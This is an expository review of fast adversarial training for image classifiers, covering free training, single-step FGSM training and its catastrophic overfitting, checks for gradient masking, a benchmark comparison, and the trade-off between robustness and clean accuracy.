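One NeurIPS reviewer considered a budget of 2 too small to reflect the model's robustness. Attacks of that size still defeat an ordinary ResNet-50 almost completely, so 43.4% is a real improvement, though against a weak attacker.

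At a budget of 4, PGD training did better than free training. A ResNet-50 trained with two-step PGD reached 64.1% clean accuracy and 36.3% robust accuracy, while Free-4 reached 60.2% and 31.8%. PGD training took 3.46 times as long, but it was about 4 points better on both measures, so it did not gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, free training matched two-step PGD. Even if m = 4 was the best choice at a budget of 2, it may not be the best at a budget of 4, and searching for a better value would be slow, because four free runs on ImageNet would take longer than one run of two-step PGD training.

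Shafahi and colleagues then tried a larger network. Mądry and colleagues had argued that robust classification needs a network with more capacity, one that can represent more complicated decision boundaries. Free-4 training of a ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers as a ResNet-50, raised both clean and robust accuracy by roughly 4 points. That nearly closed the gap to the PGD-trained ResNet-50.

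The larger network took about 2.4 times as long to train as the free ResNet-50, or about 70% of the time two-step PGD took on the smaller network. The time saved for a similar result therefore shrinks from 71% to about 30%. A ResNet-152 also needs more computation to classify each image after training. PGD training would probably have benefited from the extra capacity too, so the test shows that capacity helps free training but not that free training is the better method at equal capacity.

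### In what sense the method is free

The method is called "free" because it removes almost all of the extra computation that adversarial training normally adds. On CIFAR-10, Free-8 took five minutes longer than ordinary training.

Shafahi and colleagues described free training as 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. The lower figure matches the training times measured on CIFAR-10. The upper figure is roughly what you get by counting passes through the network for thirty-step PGD. The measured speed-up over two-step PGD was only 2.6 times on CIFAR-100 and 3.46 times on ImageNet.

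Free training added no overhead to ordinary training on the same schedule, but that schedule was slow. *Fast is better than free* points out that free training still needed more than ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, although ordinary training could be done in minutes and hours respectively.

The robust models were also less accurate on clean images. The best free models lost 9.1 points on CIFAR-10, 16.7 on CIFAR-100 and 11.6 on ImageNet at a budget of 2. PGD-7 lost 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.0 on CIFAR-100, so most of this loss seems to come from adversarial training itself rather than from reusing gradients.

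### Was the robustness real?

All the robust accuracies above come from attacks that follow gradients. They would be too high if the networks had weaknesses that following the gradients did not reveal, a problem called gradient masking. The obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found are a form of masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, but masking can also develop unintentionally during training.

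Free training was a particular concern because each of its attack updates moves pixels by the full budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that weak adversarial training can defeat FGSM by making the local gradient point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. It also advises against testing only with the attack used in training, since a model can overfit to that attack.

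Shafahi and colleagues relied mainly on three checks: repeated attacks from random starting points, plots of the loss around test images, and visual inspection of large adversarial changes.

Neither restarts nor more steps exposed a large weakness in Free-8 that PGD-20 had missed. When the loss has many small peaks, PGD can get stuck on one of them, and a new starting point may lead it to a higher one. Ten restarts lowered Free-8's accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.82% to 46.33%, about the same drop as for the PGD-7 model. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered it to 46.19%.

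Some masked models fail such tests badly. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined logit squeezing, a defence that takes little compute and discourages large output scores. On handwritten digits, a model trained this way kept 70.6% accuracy under PGD with default settings. More and larger steps cut this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts cut it to 5.0%. The accuracy of a digit classifier trained with PGD fell much less over the same three attacks, from 95.2% to 92.7% and then 88.0%.

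The last figure also shows the limit of ten restarts. Thousands of restarts found failures that a single run had missed, even in an adversarially trained model. As Mosbach and colleagues explain, any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack may lower. Guaranteeing a minimum requires a mathematical proof, which free training does not provide.

**Loss surfaces.** Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had shown how a plot can reveal masking. They moved an image in two directions, one given by the sign of its gradient and the other chosen at random, and plotted the loss at each point. For adversarial logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues' defence, the surface was sometimes "bumpier" than for an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps, but with enough of them it reduced accuracy to 0.6%,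 compared with the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported. (Kannan and colleagues replied that their figure came from different, unreleased models.)

Shafahi and colleagues made similar plots for Free-8 and the PGD-7 model around a few CIFAR-10 images. Both surfaces were smooth and fairly flat, which is evidence against the kind of masking found in logit pairing. But each plot shows a two-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, and adversarial examples could lie outside that slice. One NeurIPS reviewer also wanted a non-robust model in the figure, because readers could get little sense from two robust models of what a bad surface would look like.

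Adversarial changes to an image usually look like noise when the target is an ordinary network, but large changes made to fool a PGD-trained network often look like features of the wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues attacked Free-8 with a budget of 30, well above the 8 used in training, and the altered images resembled the classes that the network assigned to them. Attacks on the PGD-7 model had the same result.

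Later research supports a connection between this property and robustness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it under randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common answer. So adversarial training is not the only way to produce it. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have gradients that make sense to people and found that this made them more robust. Interpretable changes are therefore some evidence of real robustness, but they do not measure how many images an attacker could still get misclassified.

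Gradient-free attacks provide a more direct check. One such attack, SPSA, estimates a direction from the model's outputs at random nearby points. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the submission mentioned SPSA but did not report a test with it. Such a test might not have been conclusive, since Mosbach and colleagues measured 54.1% accuracy under SPSA on the logit-squeezing model that strong PGD reduced to 5.0%.

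Athalye and colleagues had given testers five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

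They cautioned that these signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, confirmed this with a defence that injects random noise into the network and passed the test even though its robustness came mainly from obfuscation. Free training doesn't rely on noise at test time, so this counterexample isn't evidence against it, but a clean result on all five signs would not have proved that its robustness was free of obfuscation.

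Croce and Hein later ran several of the missing tests on the released free model. Its accuracy was 51.95% under their gradient-free Square Attack and 41.64% under their strongest gradient attack. Gradient attacks are expected to do more damage when a model's gradients are useful, so severe gradient masking is unlikely. However, the model was unusually sensitive to the attacker's settings. Under standard PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, its accuracy ranged from 44.45% to 48.83% depending on the step size, while Mądry and colleagues' model stayed between 44.83% and 46.46%. The free model had a small lead over that model in the original CIFAR-10 tests, but under the full AutoAttack set its accuracy was lower, at 41.47% compared with 44.04%.

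## Single-step training and the sudden loss of robustness

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that training on one-step FGSM examples can work after all if each attack starts from a random point. Their method took less time than free training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, a network trained this way can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, and researchers were still proposing new explanations for this in late 2026.

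### FGSM from a random start

The method handles each minibatch in four steps:

1. Draw every entry of the perturbation δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Run x + δ forward and backward once, and move δ by α · sign(input gradient).
3. Clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Run the perturbed images forward and backward again, and update the weights.

This takes two passes per weight update, compared with one for free training and eight for PGD-7.

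Wong and colleagues developed the method because they suspected that free training produces robust models mainly because its starting perturbation is non-zero. They compared several starting perturbations on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The robust accuracies below are for a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Starting perturbation | Step size α | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
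| Left over from the previous minibatch | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Both non-zero starts prevented the failure at a step size of 8, as expected. The last row is a problem for the explanation, because a random start did not help a network trained with a step size of 16.

Other researchers had tried a random start in 2017, with a smaller initial perturbation and half the step size. When Wong and colleagues ran that version ten times on handwritten digits, its robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. Their own version averaged 86.2% and varied by less than a point.

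A network trained on such a weak attack might only appear robust. To check, they trained small digit classifiers and used formal verification to calculate the exact share of test images whose classification no perturbation within a given budget could change. At a budget of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, that share was 96.8% for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training. Exact calculation takes too long for larger networks, so they tested the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks only with attacks.

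### How much of the speed came from the schedule

Besides the new attack, Wong and colleagues borrowed training techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train accurate networks quickly. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily to a peak and then falls back to zero, which lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which newer GPUs process faster.

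Neither technique depends on FGSM, so the researchers applied both to all three training methods and looked for the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Trips through the data | Passes per minibatch on each trip | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 17.5 |
| Free-8 | 10 | 8 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 2 | 6.3 |

With a good learning-rate schedule, free training lost its entire speed advantage over PGD training. Free training updated the weights more often, but both methods still had to go through the dataset ten times with eight forward-backward passes per minibatch, or 80 passes over the dataset in total. FGSM training was faster because it needed only 30.

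On the same GPU, the original code took 4,966 minutes for PGD-7 and 674 for Free-8. The new setup was about 280 times faster for PGD and 39 times faster for free training. These speedups overstate the effect of the schedule and the arithmetic because the original code also trained a much wider network.

The 45% target also favours FGSM. When Wong and colleagues trained for longer, PGD-7 reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, 4.6 points above their best FGSM model. Free-8 reached 46.2% in 21 minutes, but its clean accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 82.5% for PGD-7 and 83.8% for FGSM. One-step training is therefore the quickest way to get a moderately robust model, but these results don't support the paper's stronger claim that it is as effective as PGD training.

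On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12.1 hours on four GPUs and Free-4 took 52.2. Part of this difference arose because the Free-4 run used 32-bit arithmetic. Mixed precision would have shortened it to 38.8 hours, reducing FGSM's speed-up from 4.3 times to 3.2. FGSM also used fewer epochs and trained on smaller images at first.

The faster model was less accurate on clean images. With a budget of 2, FGSM and Free-4 had nearly the same robust accuracy (43.4% and 43.3%), but clean accuracy was 60.9% for FGSM and 64.4% for Free-4. With a budget of 4, free training was more accurate on both measures, with 60.4% clean and 31.1% robust accuracy, compared with 55.5% and 30.2% for FGSM.

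It is unclear how fast free training could become on ImageNet. When Wong and colleagues ran it with the full FGSM recipe and the same amount of computation, it reached only 27.8% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4. They had not tuned the recipe for free training, and they cautioned that more epochs might restore its performance.

### How the collapse unfolds

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust, then loses its resistance to PGD within an epoch or two. Its accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time, so anyone who monitors only the training attack sees an improvement. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a collapse on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from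 43.5% to 86.7%.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network with plain FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the steep part of the fall lasted only 75 batches. A three-step PGD attack missed the collapse completely, giving a robust accuracy of 86% for the ruined network. A quick check during training can therefore be misleading unless the attack uses enough steps.

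The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training minibatch after each epoch and ended training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. The zero-start model then retained 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%, about 14 points below that of the model trained from a random start.

A random start raises the perturbation budget at which FGSM training collapses, but does not prevent the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 tests, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6, while the random-start version worked up to 9 and had 0% robust accuracy at 10. Free-8 and two-step PGD also collapsed, although at larger budgets than plain FGSM, so free training's good results at a budget of 8 do not show that it avoids the collapse at larger budgets.

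The results were different on ImageNet, where plain FGSM training didn't collapse at budgets of 2 or 4. At 6, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so this reversal may have been chance.

### Variety or size

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from a zero start changes each pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so a network could learn to resist only those changes. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations did tend to lie between zero and the full budget.

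Free training fits this explanation poorly, because its perturbations take the same few values and it does not collapse at a budget of 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found more direct evidence against it. They ran ten-step PGD training but pushed every entry of the final perturbation out to −8 or +8. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so intermediate values were not necessary for robustness.

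They argued that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. If a pixel starts at +5 and the gradient sends it down by 10, it ends at −5, short of the edge. For a step size α, the typical size of an entry (its root mean square) is:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 and α = 10, this comes to about 7.1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore went back to a zero start and reduced the step from 8 to 7. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, nearly the same as the 45.6% from a random start and far above the 36.4% from full steps of 8. The formula also explains the last row of the earlier table. At α = 16 it gives exactly 8, because a step that large moves every entry to the edge of the allowed range, wherever it started.

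FGSM treats the loss as linear, an approximation that is more accurate over a shorter step. But training on smaller perturbations gives the network less exposure to attacks that use the full perturbation budget.

*SORA*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes the collapse to a fixed step size. The researchers attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of other sizes. In one network trained with a budget of 8, accuracy stayed high at a step of 6 but dropped sharply at a step of 2. The network had learned to classify correctly near the point the training attack reaches, and the loss surface had a ridge between that point and the clean image. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting.

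Their repair adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Computing curvature directly would be slow, so they compare the input gradient at the start of the attack with the input gradient at the perturbed image. The second gradient is almost free, because the backward pass for the weight update also yields it, as in free training. The maximum step for the next minibatch is then:

α* = min(2ε, α₀ / (1 − v))

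Here α₀ is a constant, and v is a running average of how well the two gradients agree, with v = 1 when the loss is linear. The steps become shorter as agreement falls. The method also draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

SORA's most impressive results are on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset on which many fast methods fail. SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two established one-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, stayed below 2%. Removing the adaptive step size cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel cut it only to 45.4%. The SORA paper emphasises variety as well as step size, but on this dataset the step size made nearly all the difference. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive step size stayed at its maximum almost throughout, so there was little to correct.

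### Lost gradient alignment

A one-step attack finds the exact worst case if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this using what they call gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are almost at right angles, so the FGSM step is little better than a guess.

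In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. An untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown far larger than the other filters' weights. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

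Alignment and robustness fell in the same epoch, so this record alone doesn't show which fell first. Pan's finer measurements suggest that alignment did. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD attack's direction declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness fell only afterward. The measure of gradient similarity in *SORA* also began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD diverged.

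Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the role of gradient alignment directly, which gives better evidence than timing. They added a penalty, GradAlign, that grows as the two gradients diverge. With it, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at budgets of 16, 24 or 32, so keeping the gradients aligned was enough to prevent the failure in their setting. However, the method has to differentiate through a gradient, which made training take three times as long as plain FGSM.

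Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, tried to remove that extra computation. Comparing the network's output scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then dropped the comparison and found that adding noise to the training images was enough.

GradAlign has also failed when others tested it. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16, and all three runs collapsed. The two groups used different training settings, which may explain the failure, but a user cannot assume that the penalty will work without tuning.

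### A shortcut through the perturbation

Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. In catastrophic overfitting, the FGSM perturbation would be the trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The network can then use this information to lower its training loss without becoming more robust.

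This would explain why some collapsed networks do better on attacked images than on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, one of Zhao and colleagues' networks correctly classified 39.4% of clean test images and 47.4% of images attacked with FGSM.

The researchers' best evidence that class-wide perturbation patterns contribute to the collapse is an experiment that suppressed them. They kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised the network when new perturbations resembled it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16, the penalty raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 34%, and training stayed stable.

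A second piece of evidence, which is harder to interpret, is that the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a healthy network but overlapped completely after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the gradient now flows through a separate pathway in the network. But a strong trigger for each class should keep the groups apart, so they conclude that the trigger is weak.

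One epoch of ordinary training on clean images, a standard way to remove backdoors, could restore a collapsed network's robustness, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed. Collapsed networks had a few weights far from the average for their layer, much like the oversized filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network. Penalizing these outliers was a longer-lasting repair and kept all three runs stable at a budget of 16, with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training. A standard penalty on all large weights did not prevent the collapse.

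The outlier penalty also helped with a related problem, which supports the comparison. Some data owners add class-specific patterns to images so that networks trained on them learn the patterns and little else. With a pattern budget of 4, the penalty raised such a network's accuracy on clean images from 17.5% to 86.7%. With a budget of 8, accuracy rose from 9.9% to only 46.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong pattern is easy to associate with a label, so the network doesn't need unusual weights to use it.

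Some images may contribute more to the collapse than others. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), the same group identifies images that the network classifies with low confidence as the main cause, and adjusts the perturbation and training signal for each image accordingly. This fits Pan's measurements, in which images that the network classified by a narrow margin before the collapse lost their robustness first, some at least 100 batches before the typical image.

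### Why training does not undo the damage

The explanations so far concern how a network goes wrong. Pan asked why continued training fails to bring it back, and looked for the answer in an average of the weights. After each update, many training programs also update a second copy of the network:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Here w is the current set of weights and w̄ is their running average, which mostly reflects the last few thousand updates. Keeping the average takes extra memory but hardly any computation.

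During a collapse in plain FGSM training, the current weights fell from 44% to 11% accuracy under ten-step PGD in 100 batches, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. (Pan had to recompute the batch normalization statistics for the averaged network, which otherwise performed at chance level.)

Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but in the pairs saved after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Gradient descent reverses a change only if the change raised the loss, so it had almost no tendency to return to the robust weights.

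This is a better explanation of why the network fails to recover than of why it loses robustness in the first place. Pan's theory treats the movement of the weights as random drift under noisy gradients, which averaging would largely cancel out. But Pan also reports that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Something must cause that consistent drift, and one candidate is a shortcut of the kind Zhao and colleagues describe.

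The repair resets the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. This works only if the average is still robust. With plain FGSM, the resets gave just 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan therefore combined the resets with a stronger one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

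Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of that method collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with resets, where accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. But the reset rule acted in only one of those four runs. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the first reset in that run came one epoch later, and the network finished at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. In another test, a run collapsed while its accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, which this rule cannot detect.

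### The FastAT Benchmark

Researchers usually tested these methods with different networks, schedules and data, so the published numbers are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and used each to train an 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs with a budget of 8, the same learning-rate schedule and no outside data. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images and reported the mean of three runs.

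Each cell below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack (both in percent) and training time in seconds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-AT (free training) | 75.2 / 44.3 / 1,979 | 49.0 / 21.8 / 1,981 | 36.1 / 13.5 / 8,293 |
| FGSM-RS (random start) | 77.7 / 43.1 / 1,902 | 49.0 / 21.4 / 2,066 | 43.9 / 16.3 / 8,129 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 / 48.0 / 5,612 | 54.6 / 25.4 / 5,613 | 45.4 / 17.9 / 35,944 |
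| LIET | 80.7 / 50.0 / 2,605 | 50.5 / 26.6 / 2,344 | 44.8 / 19.9 / 11,463 |
| PGD-AT | 85.4 / 44.3 / 6,954 | 59.1 / 21.4 / 6,724 | 51.4 / 17.0 / 28,575 |
| PGD-AT-WA (weight-averaged) | 82.4 / 50.5 / 7,027 | 57.6 / 26.9 / 7,015 | 48.1 / 19.8 / 28,573 |

How well free training does in these figures depends on which PGD row is the right comparison. It matches the robustness of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 in 28% of the time, but is 6.2 points behind PGD-AT-WA.

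The benchmark paper says weight averaging was applied to every method, yet it lists PGD training with and without averaging as separate entries. PGD-AT's memory use peaked at 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while PGD-AT-WA, FGSM-RS and Free-AT all used 1.39 or 1.40 GB. The two PGD rows also differ by about 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet. PGD-AT therefore probably kept no averaged copy of the weights, and PGD-AT-WA is the like-for-like comparison with FGSM-RS and Free-AT. Pan's later paper also describes the averaged weights as part of the benchmark's protocol.

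In that comparison, free training takes a little over a quarter of PGD's time but is less robust on all three datasets, by 5.1 to 6.3 points. Its clean accuracy is also lower, by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on Tiny-ImageNet. These results differ from those of 2019, when free and PGD training tied.

Pan and Yao's use of common settings prevented anyone from favouring a method through tuning, but it may have disadvantaged free training. When Wong and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate for each method, they settled on 0.04 for free training and 0.2 for the other two. They also found that free training gained the least from a cyclic schedule. Pan and Yao used a rate of 0.1 and a similar schedule for all the methods.

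LIET, a 2025 one-step method, comes within half a point of weight-averaged PGD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and slightly exceeds it on Tiny-ImageNet. It takes 33% to 40% of the time. LIET removes label information during training, which fits the idea of a shortcut through the perturbation. Its clean accuracy is lower than PGD's on all three datasets, by as much as 7 points on CIFAR-100. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

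On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevents collapse at this budget but saves little time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took longer than PGD training and produced a less robust model.

Weight averaging improved robust accuracy more than many of the specialised methods did. If it is the only difference between the two PGD rows, it added 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and increased training time by at most about 4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points.

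Weight averaging and checkpoint selection also keep many collapses from showing up in the final scores. Plain FGSM training has 37.3% robust accuracy in the benchmark, although the accuracy of its final weights would be close to 0% after a collapse. Pan examined 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed. In four of them, the averaged weights collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven they never did. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the record.

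Some methods still give results that vary widely between training runs. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard deviation was 5.3 points for FGSM-RS and 25.3 points for ELLE, a method that encourages a straighter loss. ELLE's average of 32.5% is therefore a poor guide to the result of a single run. The standard deviation for LIET and weight-averaged PGD was 0.15 points.

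## The costs that cheaper training leaves in place

Free and single-step training reduce the computation needed to generate attacks during training. Robust models still lose accuracy on clean images, about 9 points for Free-8 on CIFAR-10. The best robust models also depend on larger networks, more data and longer training.

### Why robustness might lower accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a simple case in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs. But every input lies within ε of a stripe of the other class, so an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can always change the classifier's answer, which reduces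 its accuracy to 0%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

The example is artificial in that moving an input into the next stripe also changes its correct label, whereas an attack on a photograph of a cat is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a case closer to what may happen in image classifiers. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and d weak features, each a random number with mean ηy and variance 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but averaging many of them reduces the noise. If η = 3/√d, which is only 0.03 for 10,000 weak features, the sign of the average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time.

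An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The attacked input then looks like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Only 5% of ordinary inputs are like that, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the inputs whose strong feature matches the label, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. The general bound is:

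robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

Here δ is the error rate on clean inputs, and p is how often the strong feature matches the label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the data distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern. When training images were scarce, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images, most clearly for handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the robust models became less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

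*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, also found that the more accurate models were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the perturbation needed to fool a model shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the models differ in many other ways, so this correlation does not show that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

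These constructions prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the conflict may not arise for photographs. If every two images from different classes differ by more than twice the perturbation budget in at least one pixel value, the same perturbed image cannot come from both classes. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier would then exist, although training might not find it.

Zhang and colleagues turned the trade-off into a training method called TRADES. They split errors under attack into two groups: inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right but that lie too close to a decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

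loss on the clean image + β · (largest change in the output within the budget)

Raising β should improve robustness but lower clean accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at RobustBench, TRADES has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. TRADES is therefore about 2 points lower on clean accuracy and about 9 points higher on robustness.

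With much more training data, raising β no longer reliably trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES to train vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. They added 50 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures in small steps. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

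In a second experiment, the same group trained their smaller transformer only on the real CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both figures rose by about 17 points, so much of the lost clean accuracy came from a shortage of data. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the effect is probably smaller for other architectures.

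The extra images can also be real. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels additional images and a second model trains robustly on those images and the original labeled ones.

Wu and colleagues' best robust transformer has 95.76% clean accuracy, slightly above the 94.78% of the old ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. Compared with that figure, robustness still lowers clean accuracy by around 4 points, less than half of the loss in 2019.

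### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

The year before free training, several of the same Maryland researchers proved that for some kinds of data, no defence can fully succeed (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, 2018).

Their proof uses isoperimetric inequalities, which give the minimum amount a region grows when its boundary moves outward. In high dimensions, this growth is very large. Extending half of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, by a tenth of the radius covers all but about one ten-millionth of the sphere. So if a classifier assigns a class to no more than half the sphere, almost every point is either misclassified or close to a point with a different label.

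For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the theorem considers a random image from a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The classifier gets this image wrong, or an attacker can make it do so with a perturbation of Euclidean length ε, with probability at least:

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the class's highest density, on a scale where a uniform distribution over all possible images has a density of 1. The theorem applies regardless of how the classifier works or was trained.

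For a uniform class and ε = 1, the bound is 99.97%. But real images are far from uniform because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so U may be extremely large. A per-pixel budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 allows a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. At that length, the bound falls below zero once U passes about 2 billion. Confining 31 of the 3,072 values to half their range would make U that large. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier that resists the attacks used to test free training.

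The theorem is even weaker for per-pixel budgets. At a budget of 8, its formula gives a negative value even for uniform data. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and noted that better mathematics wouldn't remove it, because some regions grow almost as slowly as the bound allows.

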